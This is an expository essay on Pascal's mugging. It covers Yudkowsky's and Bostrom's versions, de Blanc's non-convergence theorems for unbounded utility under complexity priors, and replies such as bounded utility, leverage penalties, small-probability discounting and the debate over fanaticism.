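Suppose the mugger threatens a googolplex people, which is 10 to the power of a googol. The program has to raise ten to a power once more, which might take another 100 bits and would lower the probability to about 1 in 10³⁰⁴⁰. The expected number of deaths is then 10 to the power of (a googol minus 3,040), and subtracting 3,040 from a googol makes practically no difference. The story would need more than a googol bits for its improbability to cancel the stakes, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

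The program for 3^^^^3 is also short, since it only has to repeat one simple operation. It would run for an unimaginably long time, but the prior depends on a program's length, not its running time or memory use. Yudkowsky suggests a fraction written as a decimal point, enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

The AI might also consider that the stranger could kill the people *because* it paid him. This possibility would cancel out the threat only if paying and refusing were equally likely to lead to the deaths. Even a tiny difference in probability, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh everything else the AI cared about.

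### Bostrom's mugger

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a short dialogue in which Pascal is the victim and the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. The mugger has forgotten his gun, but he asks for Pascal's wallet anyway. He promises to come back tomorrow with double its value, then raises the offer to ten times its value. Pascal refuses, but admits there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times. Pascal still refuses. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

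The mugger then recognises Pascal as someone who maximises expected utility and counts utility in happy days of life. Pascal confirms this, and the mugger announces that he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can provide any finite amount of money or utility. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion. He puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10¹⁶.

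The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which the mugger calls 1 util. Trading it for a promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would have an expected gain of zero. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days instead.

| | The mugger delivers (1 in 10¹⁶) | The mugger does not deliver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand over the wallet | 10¹⁸ − 1 | −1 |
| Keep the wallet | 0 | 0 |

Handing over the wallet has an expected utility of 10¹⁸/10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 utils, which the mugger calls a surplus of nearly 100. Pascal says that criticisms of his Wager have made him begin to doubt the mathematics of infinity. The mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal gives him the wallet.

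### What the mugger exploits

In the dialogue, Pascal accepts that his utility is unbounded. He also accepts that it is additive, so 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. He is not averse to risk, and he does not value a day less because it comes later. The mugger uses all four commitments, but some matter more than others.

The number of days the mugger must promise depends on whether their utilities add up. If *n* extra days were worth only the square root of *n* utils, 10¹⁸ days would be worth a billion utils, and at Pascal's odds the expected value of the promise would be less than the value of the wallet. But the mugger could then make the offer worthwhile again by promising more than 10³² days, much as Menger restored the St Petersburg paradox by raising the prizes.

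Someone who is risk-averse because each extra day of life is worth less to him than the last will still accept the mugger's offer if the prize is large enough and his utility has no upper bound. Someone who is risk-averse for other reasons may refuse, but he is no longer simply maximising expected utility.

Discounting the future would be more of an obstacle. The days the mugger promises would last about 2.7 quadrillion years. If Pascal valued each year 1% less than the one before, even an endless run of happy days would be worth no more than about 36,500 happy days now, and a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of those is worth almost nothing. The mugger would have to promise better days instead of more of them, which he says he can do, since he offers any finite amount of utility. He tells Pascal that knowing his views on risk aversion and discounting, both of which Pascal rejects, isn't strictly necessary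 but "makes things easier".

The mugger's argument requires utility to be unbounded. If utility were capped at a trillion utils, for example, and Pascal put the odds of the mugger keeping his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, no promise could have an expected value above 1/10,000 of a util.

Pascal's fifth concession is about probability. When the mugger offers livres, Pascal lowers his estimate as the sums grow. Later he gives one probability for *any* promise before hearing what it is, so the mugger can choose a payoff large enough to outweigh the low probability.

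Yudkowsky's mugging works even if the victim lowers the probability after hearing the number, because a complexity prior doesn't let him lower it enough. For this reason, *Pascal's Muggle* argues that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the original problem. A penalty of 60 bits is enough to cancel 10¹⁸ days, and Yudkowsky would readily assign a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸ to a random person controlling the universe. He thinks that ordinary claims about a universe of 10⁸⁰ atoms should not cause the difficulty either. The stakes have to be at least something like a googolplex, which is written with an exponent on top of another exponent.

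### De Blanc's theorem

In the same year as Yudkowsky's post, the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that the problem goes beyond a single bad trade. Suppose someone gives some probability above zero to every computable possibility, meaning every one that a program could work out, and puts no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. When they add up probability times utility over all the possibilities, the sum never settles on a finite number.

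The precise version, from de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, has these assumptions:

1. The environment is an unknown function that turns each input (what the agent does) into an output (what happens as a result). Whole numbers stand for both.
2. The agent has tried finitely many inputs. It gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
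3. The probabilities do not shrink too fast. If we number all the programs, some computable formula gives a positive lower limit on the probability of each hypothesis. A complexity prior passes this test.
4. Utility depends on the output and is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function. Any unbounded utility function that is itself computable meets this condition.

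The expected utility of trying a new input *k* is the sum, over all hypotheses *f*, of *p*(*f*) × *U*(*f*(*k*)), where *p*(*f*) is the probability of *f* and *U*(*f*(*k*)) is the utility of what happens if *f* is true. De Blanc proves that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, this sum does not converge, meaning that it approaches no finite value as we add more terms. If the utility function is bounded, the sum always converges.

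The proof shows that infinitely many terms are too big. Let *B*(*x*) be the largest output that any of the first *x* programs on the numbered list gives for input *k*. De Blanc shows that *B* exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of *x*. If some computable function stayed larger than *B* from some point on, a program on the list could use that function to output a number larger than *B* at the program's own position, which would contradict the definition of *B*.

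He then matches each record output with a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far but predicts, for input *k*, an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the record. Because of the third assumption, the odds against these hypotheses grow no faster than some computable function. The records exceed that function infinitely often, and each time they do, the probability times the utility is at least 1 in absolute value. The terms therefore do not shrink towards zero, so their sum cannot converge.

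### Why this is worse than losing a wallet

Bostrom's Pascal makes a foolish trade, but he can calculate which option has the higher expected utility, and he could still make sensible decisions about everything else. De Blanc's agent cannot calculate the expected utility of any act it has not already tried. The expected utility of keeping the wallet is undefined, as is that of going home or making tea, so the agent cannot choose between them by picking the act with the highest expected utility.

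This happens even if no one makes a threat. The sum covers every hypothesis that fits the evidence, including some on which making tea causes a being outside the universe to create 3^^^3 happy people, or to kill them. A mugger only draws attention to one of these hypotheses. *Pascal's Muggle* says that "our expected utilities don't converge at all" and that the original post unfortunately did not make clear that the problem was general. A small chance of affecting 3^^4 people would dominate our decisions until we considered the even smaller chance of affecting 3^^5.

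Yudkowsky contrasts this with prediction, where a complexity prior works well. To predict whether it will rain, we can add up the probability of rain under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis. No hypothesis can give rain a probability above 1, so the long, improbable ones soon stop mattering. Utilities have no such cap, so an improbable hypothesis can matter more than all the likelier ones put together.

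A real computer could consider only finitely many hypotheses, so it would always get a finite sum. But the sum would depend on where it stopped, and considering a few more hypotheses could reverse its decision.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result of de Blanc's first paper from a single choice to the whole plan of action, or policy, of an agent that acts and observes in turn forever. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every plan is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent has "no way to choose between policies using expected utility".

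De Blanc discusses which assumptions one could drop to avoid this result. His utility function depends only on what the agent perceives, and he calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, because it is like caring about how your family appears to you instead of about your family. The theorem does not cover utilities that depend on the world itself, though he thinks the argument might extend to some of them. An agent could also rule out some computable environments altogether, or have a utility function that no program can calculate. He suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy.

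So the theorem does not prove that expected utility is undefined for every person who thinks saving more lives is always better, because such a person's values need not depend on perceptions alone. But the argument about the googolplex did not assume that values depend only on perceptions. A short description can name an enormous number of lives whether the agent cares about the people or only about seeing them saved.

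Even when every plan has a defined value, there may be no best one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, and gives an example in which the agent should eventually take an action but always does better by waiting one more step. The paper guarantees that an optimal plan exists by requiring a continuous utility function, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference to utility.

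### Comparison with the St Petersburg game

The St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles each time a coin lands tails, also has an infinite expected payoff even though every prize is finite. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that the mugging is the deeper problem. They continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal, who assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He puts the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000), so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day to him.

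The mugger responds by introducing his Boss, who guarantees that whenever he promises *x* days, 2ˣ of his colleagues will silently promise the same. Pascal had guessed that a promise of *x* days had a probability of 1 in 2ˣ, and the number of colleagues exactly cancels this. The terms of his sum now approach a millionth instead of zero, so the total grows without limit. Pascal thinks the story about the colleagues is crazy and divides everything by 1,000 quadrillion, but the total still grows without limit. He complains that he won only four rubles in St Petersburg last week after paying a million to play a game that used the same trick.

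The mugger replies that his offer is harder to dismiss than the St Petersburg game, in which somebody had to provide a coin and show that they had money. Jeffrey dismissed that game by calling the host a liar, but Pascal has already allowed for the chance that the mugger is lying. People may also be reluctant to pay much to play the St Petersburg game because extra money is worth less and less to them and they have limited time to spend it. The mugger avoids this problem because he can offer whatever Pascal values, including more time.

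Hiller and Hasan's other reason is that the mugger's bargain is always available. Their mugger could make it a standing offer, open to anyone who wires him money at any hour. He then tells the reader that the next person you meet might secretly be him, with an unspoken promise to reward you for handing over your wallet. You cannot avoid possibilities like this one the way you can avoid a casino.

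In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) takes the opposite view of the two cases, calling maximising expected value "less plausible" in cases like the mugging but "intolerably paradoxical" in the St Petersburg game. That seems right for Bostrom's version of the mugging, where maximising expected value gives a clear answer of 99 utils that most people dislike. His judgement is harder to accept for Yudkowsky's version, where the sums may not converge.

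Hiller and Hasan's contrast also assumes that the St Petersburg game happens in a casino, but Hájek and Smithson's reply to Jeffrey applies outside casinos too. Anyone who thinks there is a positive probability that making tea will start such a game, with prizes in utility, must assign infinite expected utility to making tea. The game then needs no coin or bank, and is as hard to avoid as the mugger.

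## Ways of refusing the mugger and what each costs

De Blanc suggested a bounded utility function as perhaps the simplest way to keep expected utilities finite. Other writers keep utility unbounded and look for the mistake in the probabilities. Their replies let Pascal refuse the mugger in at least some versions of the story, but they also commit him to judgements about cases that involve no mugger.

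### A ceiling on utility

If utility has a low enough ceiling, no promise can make up for Pascal's odds of 1 in 10¹⁶. Each extra happy day can still add value under such a ceiling. If *n* extra happy days are worth *n*/(*n* + 1,000,000) units, for example, the total keeps rising with *n* but never reaches one unit. On this scale, the wallet is worth roughly ten billion times more than any promise the mugger could make.

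The drawback of a ceiling on value appears in gambles at ordinary odds. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) considers someone for whom 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life already come extremely close to the ceiling, and offers them two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
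| Gamble B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

Gamble B offers vastly more happiness than gamble A at even odds, in exchange for one extra second of misery. But if the first 10¹⁰ years of happiness already provide nearly all the utility possible, the remaining years can add less than the extra second takes away, so A ranks higher. Raising the limit on utility only makes the same problem appear at larger numbers, and it lets the mugger make more valuable promises.

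Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, so bounding utility lets Pascal refuse only if there is a floor as well as a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor even harder to believe in than a ceiling, since another year of a miserable life doesn't seem less bad because many such years came before it. Someone close to the floor would also take appalling risks. Suppose a coin flip will give him either 10¹⁰ years of misery or a pleasant hour. He would accept 10⁸⁰ years of misery if he loses in exchange for one more second of pleasure if he wins.

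If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, what we should do now can depend on the distant past. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that earlier generations also lived extremely well. The historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the records are fake and the past was horrible. If the records are right, the world's value is already near the ceiling and hardly anything can raise it. So an act that helps a few people, but only if the conspiracy theory is true, may be better than one that helps everyone alive if it is false, even though the ceiling was meant to stop such tiny probabilities from deciding what we do.

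Utilitarians have a further reason to refuse a ceiling on value, because they usually think that helping a thousand people is a thousand times as good as helping one. They could say that value has no limit but that we should be averse to risk. The best-known theory of this kind is the philosopher Lara Buchak's, in which a chance *p* of a prize *y*, with nothing otherwise, is worth *r*(*p*) × *u*(*y*), where *u* measures the prize's value and *r* expresses an attitude to risk. A cautious Pascal might use *r*(*p*) = *p*² and treat his 1 in 10¹⁶ chance as 1 in 10³², but without a ceiling on *u*, the mugger could still get the wallet by promising more than 10³² days.

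### Making large promises harder to believe

The careful Pascal in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue tries to protect himself by assigning lower probabilities to promises of more days. After the mugger's Boss defeats his first formula, he switches to one where the probability falls exponentially with the number of days, which reduces the deal's expected value to about 10⁻²⁵ days. When the mugger asks why he chose that formula, Pascal admits his only reason is that he wants the result to be small.

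In response to Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson offered a reason to doubt the mugger more as the number of lives at stake grows. If the mugger's story is true, the fate of *N* people depends on what one person does with five dollars. Hardly anyone can be in that position, because for each person with that power there are *N* without it. So before you consider any other evidence, the chance that you have it should be about 1 in *N*. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

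Suppose the rest of the story has a probability of one in a trillion. The penalty divides that by *N*, the number of people whose fate your five dollars would decide. Multiplying by *N* gives an expected loss of a trillionth of a life, whether the mugger threatens a million people or 3^^^^3, so he gains nothing by naming a larger number. The penalty also limits de Blanc's sums for someone who cares only about how many people live or die. The *N* in the stakes cancels the *N* in the penalty, leaving only the probabilities of the various stories, which cannot add up to more than 1.

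Yudkowsky objects in *Pascal's Muggle* that no evidence could then persuade you, even if the mugger answered your doubts by tearing open the sky. If he has threatened a googol people, his story started with a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If there was also a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that you would hallucinate such a scene, seeing it can raise the odds of his story by a factor of at most about 10¹⁵, which still leaves them below 1 in 10⁸⁵. More miracles would not help much, since a person who is already hallucinating may well continue.

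You could accept this and say that hallucinations are far more common than people with power over a googol lives. But if the story were true, a googol people would die because you had refused to believe anything you saw.

Hanson's reasoning also depends on counting people, so it doesn't directly apply to Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. It might apply if we counted moments of experience instead, since someone with 10¹⁸ happy days ahead would be unlikely to find himself in the alley just before they began. Even then, it wouldn't help an AI that wants paperclips, because paperclips have no experiences and so the AI could not have been one of them.

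Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that we treat claims like the mugger's as very unreliable measurements. His method starts from a prior, meaning a view about how much good actions of this sort tend to do before one looks at the particular case. It then combines the prior with the new estimate, and the less precise of the two counts for less. If the prior is a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, and the new estimate is *X* with a standard error of *s*, the adjusted estimate is

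*X*/(1 + *s*²)

An estimate of 100 with a standard error of 1 becomes 50 after the adjustment, so good evidence still has a large effect. But a mugger's claims get less reliable as they get larger. If the standard error equals the estimate, *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(1 + *X*²).

| Claimed value *X* (standard error also *X*) | Adjusted value |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 |
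| 10¹⁸ | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

Beyond *X* = 1, the mugger's offer becomes less valuable as he promises more. This matches the common reaction that an absurdly large promise makes a stranger less credible, and it doesn't require a ceiling on utility.

The usual reply is that the result depends on the shape of the prior. The bell curve used here has such thin tails that the chance of an action doing more than 100 units of good is about 1 in 10²¹⁷⁴, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that some people have developed vaccines. If the chance of doing more than *x* units of good (or harm) instead falls only as one over the square root of *x*, the adjusted value grows roughly as the square root of *X*, and the mugger can win by promising more. Complexity priors have even thicker tails. Karnofsky's calculation is convincing for charities whose effects we can compare with a long record of similar projects,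 but we have no such record for offers from beings outside the universe.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714, the year after he described the St Petersburg game, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended this view more recently. Discounting small probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugging, according to an online *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. If Pascal's threshold is one in a trillion, he rounds his probability of 1 in 10¹⁶ down to zero, and the promise is worth nothing to him however large it is.

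Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is problematic because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an offer of ten happy years with a probability of 1/2. If "ten happy years" is a single outcome, it is well above any sensible threshold. But the years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If we treat each way as a separate outcome, we would ignore them all and be indifferent to the offer, which is plainly wrong. Hiller and Hasan make the same point with a mugger's threat. He might knock Pascal out in 10 seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on. Pascal would be wise to step back even though each exact time has a negligible probability.

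Repeated risks cause a similar problem. Someone who follows a rule of ignoring any probability below 1 in a million will ignore a 1 in 2 million chance of death every time he takes it. Yet if two million people each take that risk once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them dies. Whether the risk is negligible depends on whether we consider each person's choice separately or all the choices together, and the rule doesn't specify which.

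Beckstead and Thomas offer the discounter a better rule, which they call tail discounting. It orders an act's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, say the worst and best 0.001%, except to break ties. Dividing an outcome into finer versions no longer matters, because the versions stay next to each other in the ordering.

The better rule still has a threshold, which produces strange results for probabilities close to it. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls a trillionth of a percent short of the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that just exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.00001, a person may ignore every prize offered at a probability of 0.00001 but give up any certain good, however large, for a big enough prize at a probability of 0.000011. Anyone who objects to the first gamble seems to have little reason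 to accept the second. A vague threshold might make the change less abrupt, but someone still has to choose roughly where to put it.

### Rival muggers

Hiller and Hasan want to keep both unbounded utility and tiny probabilities. In the last part of their dialogue, a stranger asks what might happen if Pascal refuses. One of the mugger's friends might be so pleased by the refusal that she gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for nothing. Pascal has no reason to think this absurd story less likely than the mugger's. The two possibilities cancel, so he is left comparing keeping his money with losing it. The reply resembles the many-gods objection to the Wager, although here the rival prizes are finite.

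On this account, the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing attention to one remote possibility so that he overlooks the opposing ones. Pascal may disregard the promise because those possibilities balance it, not because it is improbable. So the reply doesn't imply that we should ignore small risks in general. Driving a car, for example, slightly raises the chance of harm from climate change, and leaving the car at home isn't equally likely to cause the same harm.

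Hiller and Hasan add that the request itself is evidence against the mugger's story, since a being with power over the laws of nature would hardly need Pascal's wallet. If such a being were a thousand times less likely than an ordinary con man to ask for it, the request would cut the odds of that story by a factor of a thousand. The mugger could offset that by promising a thousand times as much, so the point helps only as part of the argument about cancellation.

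Yudkowsky had already rejected a reply of this kind because the cancellation has to be exact. The stranger answers that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one side than from the other. He also concedes that if the two sides did differ, perhaps Pascal should take the offer. Someone who has just heard a specific promise does seem to have some evidence, however weak, about which side to expect more from.

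Hiller and Hasan's reply also faces a mathematical problem. If the possible rewards on each side add up to infinity, as they do on a complexity prior with unbounded utility, subtracting one total from the other gives no definite answer. Pairing each reward with a rival of the same size makes the difference zero, but another way of pairing them could favour the mugger. The reply works well against a few muggers, but it needs something more, such as a rule for choosing the pairs, to deal with all the hypotheses that trouble de Blanc's agent.

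Someone who does want to pursue vast payoffs has a simpler reason to refuse the mugger: almost any other use of the money has a better chance of achieving them. This justifies keeping the wallet, but his other decisions would still all depend on remote possibilities of vast payoffs.

### Fifty thousand trades

The replies about probabilities all concern how much to believe a stranger. Beckstead and Thomas construct a case that stipulates the odds, so doubting them doesn't help. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each new ticket promises ten times as many years as the last, with a probability 0.1% lower.

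| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them you have exchanged a certain year for a ticket that almost certainly doesn't work, and you die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how good such gambles are must accept one of three things:

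- *Timidity.* At some point you should refuse a trade, however slightly it lowers the probability and however much it improves the prize.
- *Fanaticism.* However good a certain outcome is, and however tiny a probability, there is some finite prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- *Non-transitivity.* Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

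Capping utility and discounting small probabilities are both forms of timidity. Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity applies to long shots as well as to cases where the prize at risk is already enormous, where it might sound reasonable. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It is then changed so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that one win in a hundred goes wrong and saves only 999. That looks much better. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and so on. After 1,000 such steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original raffle, even though every step seemed a clear improvement.

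Fanaticism has trouble with games like St Petersburg. A fanatic can always construct a gamble with finite prizes that he must rank above every one of its possible results. Suppose he holds tickets for two identical gambles of this kind, which are drawn separately. Whatever the second ticket pays, he would rather have the first ticket, still undrawn, than those winnings. This seems to imply that the first ticket is better than the second, even though the two are identical.

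The fanatic also ends up close to Pascal's original argument. He prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous finite number of happy years to any life he could have for certain. Living forever is better still, so he must also prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of that, and the same reasoning works for any probability above zero. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that they can't produce infinite value. They can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for a way to produce it. If they were fanatics, they would probably keep looking, growing ever more certain of failure, as long as they weren't completely certain.

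Giving up transitivity lets you accept every trade without preferring the last ticket to the first. But if you think the last ticket is worse than the first, the devil can charge you a small fee to trade back to the certain year and then begin again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, though they think someone could fairly find that option more plausible after seeing the drawbacks of the alternatives.

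Even a person who favours timidity may not be able to act on it. Suppose you are nearly sure that utility has a ceiling but give a little credence to a theory on which it has none. Some philosophers think we should deal with uncertainty about values as we deal with uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected utility. If you do that, and you also respect any preference on which all the theories you take seriously agree, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that your own utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

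*u* = *α*₁*u*₁ + *α*₂*u*₂

If *u*₂ has no upper limit, then neither does *u*, however small the positive weight *α*₂ is. A small doubt about whether utility is bounded is therefore enough to make you a fanatic, much as a small doubt about infinite utility caused trouble in Pascal's Revenge. You could avoid this by following only the theory you think most likely to be true, but then you would ignore a theory you thought 49% likely even when far more was at stake under that theory.

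### Arguments for fanaticism

Some philosophers would rather accept fanaticism and its unwelcome implications. Riley Harris's *Summary* of Hayden Wilkinson's work opens with an example in which you have £1,500 to give away. One charity distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life with your money. Another hopes to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. Giving to the second charity can have the higher expected value, but most people find that choice absurd.

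Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. People who reject fanaticism must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let minute differences in probability decide between them. Their rankings will depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, and may disagree with the ranking they know they would reach if they learned more. By comparison, he finds fanaticism "highly plausible".

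The claim about remote events is easiest to see with small numbers. The figures here are a simple case of a general construction in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021). You can either create one happy life for certain or take a 40% chance of creating three. You don't know how many happy people live in a distant galaxy, and that number happens to be linked to the gamble.

| | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.3 |
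| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe option here | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble here | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy, whatever you do | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the gamble | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both options can lead to a total of one, two or three lives. The gamble gives a 40% chance of three and a 30% chance of one, while the safe option gives a 30% chance of three and a 40% chance of one. So anyone who thinks more lives are better should take the gamble. If the distant galaxy is irrelevant to your choice, you should also take the gamble when the galaxy is empty.

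The construction also works for smaller probabilities. For a one-in-a-million chance, a prize of 1,000,001 lives is enough. Someone who refuses all such gambles must therefore accept that what he ought to do here depends on people in another galaxy whom he cannot affect.

Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns the Indus Valley, whose ancient inhabitants we know little about. Suppose you reject fanaticism and do not prefer some long shot to a safe option. Wilkinson shows that if you are uncertain enough about how well life went in the Indus Valley, adding that uncertainty to both options can make the long shot better, because it is then at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. But if archaeologists discovered exactly how life there had gone, you would no longer prefer the long shot, whatever they had found. You therefore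 have to prefer the long shot today, even though you know that years of research would end that preference. Wilkinson finds this far more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell replies that the principles behind both arguments count against fanaticism when we apply them without restriction. The galaxy argument assumes that distant lives never affect which local option is better. Suppose a lottery creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives, with the odds of the St Petersburg game, and two poorer lotteries have the same odds but create one life fewer in each case. On that assumption, running the better lottery both here and in a distant galaxy should beat running one of the poorer lotteries in each place.

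But an extra coin can link the two poorer lotteries to the better one, so that whenever one of them creates a single life, the other creates twice as many lives as the better lottery, minus one. Together they always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of the better lottery. The two copies would therefore have to be better than something that gives the same total in every case.

Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument relies on the principle that you should not prefer one option to another if you know you would lose that preference whatever you learned. A fanatic cannot accept this principle either. Suppose he can play one of two independent games of the St Petersburg type, and he prefers the second because it has slightly better prizes at the same odds. Once he learns what the second game would pay, he would rather play the first game than take that finite prize. This will happen whatever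 the second game pays, so by Wilkinson's principle he should not have preferred it.

Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. Weaker versions of both principles, restricted to finitely many possibilities, are compatible with fanaticism and, with some further assumptions, support it. It is hard to say why an idea about distant galaxies or future discoveries should be trusted in finite cases when it fails in infinite ones. But anyone who rejects fanaticism also has to give something up. They can let the value of local choices depend on distant places, or hold that a galaxy can become so full of value that nothing added there could make up for a loss here. Russell calls all the remaining options strange and says he does not know which is right.

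The debate has continued in the journal *Ethics*, which published Wilkinson's paper and, in its January 2025 issue, Bottomley and Williamson (2024), *On the Offense against Fanaticism*. For now, every way of refusing the mugger has a drawback. Hanson's penalty and Hiller and Hasan's rival muggers are decent reasons to distrust the mugger, but neither resolves the case of the devil's tickets, where the odds are known. Any theory of choice has to address that case, regardless of the dispute over AI risk.

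## How the two arguments differ

The Wager and the mugging are both arguments for giving up something small in exchange for a chance at something enormous. Many sensible bets have the same structure.

### The same bet with three prizes

Suppose a bet costs you *c* if you lose and leaves you better off by *V* if you win, and you give winning a probability of *p*. The expected utility of betting is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is above zero when

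*p* > *c*/(*V* + *c*)

A bet is worth taking only if the probability of winning exceeds the cost divided by the sum of the payoff and the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Wager illustrates this with two coin games. In the first, you win $2 or lose $1, so the threshold is 1/3 and the game is worth playing with a fair coin. In the second, you win $1 or lose $1, so the threshold is 1/2. A fair coin's probability of winning equals that threshold, so it makes no difference whether you play.

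A bet that risks 1 unit to gain 1,000,000 breaks even when the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000,001. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected gain is about 999 units. If it is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is about 0.9 units. Two people who disagree only about the probability may reasonably choose differently, and either could change the other's mind with evidence about the odds.

If the cost stays at 1 but the payoff is infinite, as in the Wager, the expected utility is *p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × 1, which is infinite for every positive *p*. The probability above which the bet is worth taking approaches zero as the payoff grows, and is zero when the payoff is infinite. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10 million therefore gets the same advice as someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000, and evidence about the odds matters only if it reduces the probability to zero.

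The mugger's prize is finite, so the threshold is always above zero, but he can use the formula in reverse. He asks for your probability and works out what he has to promise:

*V* > *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If you stand to lose 1 and put the chance that the mugger will pay at 1 in 10 million, any payoff above 9,999,999 makes the bet favorable. If you say 1 in 10 trillion, he adds six digits to the payoff. Once he has named a figure, his offer is arithmetically an ordinary bet. In Bostrom's version, Pascal stands to lose 1 util or gain 10¹⁸ − 1, so he should accept if he thinks the probability is above 1 in 10¹⁸. He puts it at 1 in 10¹⁶, which is a hundred times higher. If Pascal had said 1 in 10²⁰, he should have refused, and the mugger would have had to offer more.

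The exact contrast is this:

- In the Wager, a single payoff makes the act worth taking at every positive probability.
- In the mugging, for every positive probability there is some finite payoff that makes the act worth taking.

Pascal's Wager relies on an infinite utility, while Pascal's mugging needs only finite utilities with no upper limit. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one after it, even if no number is larger than all of them. Pascal's mugging can therefore still work on people who reject infinite utilities. Hájek and Jackson point out that even Aristotle could accept unbounded utility, since he believed in quantities that can always grow further but doubted that any completed infinite quantity exists.

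Beckstead and Thomas show that, for someone who ranks gambles by their expected value, the second claim is true exactly when value has no upper limit. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a prize is worth more than a certain good if the prize is more than 1,000 times as valuable, and if value is unbounded there is always such a prize. So a person who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value already accepts the mugger's main premise.

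### When the probability falls as the payoff rises

The mugger's method assumes that the probability you assign to his keeping his promise doesn't fall too quickly as he raises his offer. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the careful Pascal compares the trick to a game of naming the higher number, which the person who goes second can always win, so he refuses to give any odds until he has heard the promise. This is a good answer to Bostrom's mugger, but Yudkowsky's mugger names his number first and still wins against someone who uses a complexity prior. The order in which they speak therefore matters less than how quickly the probability falls as the payoff grows.

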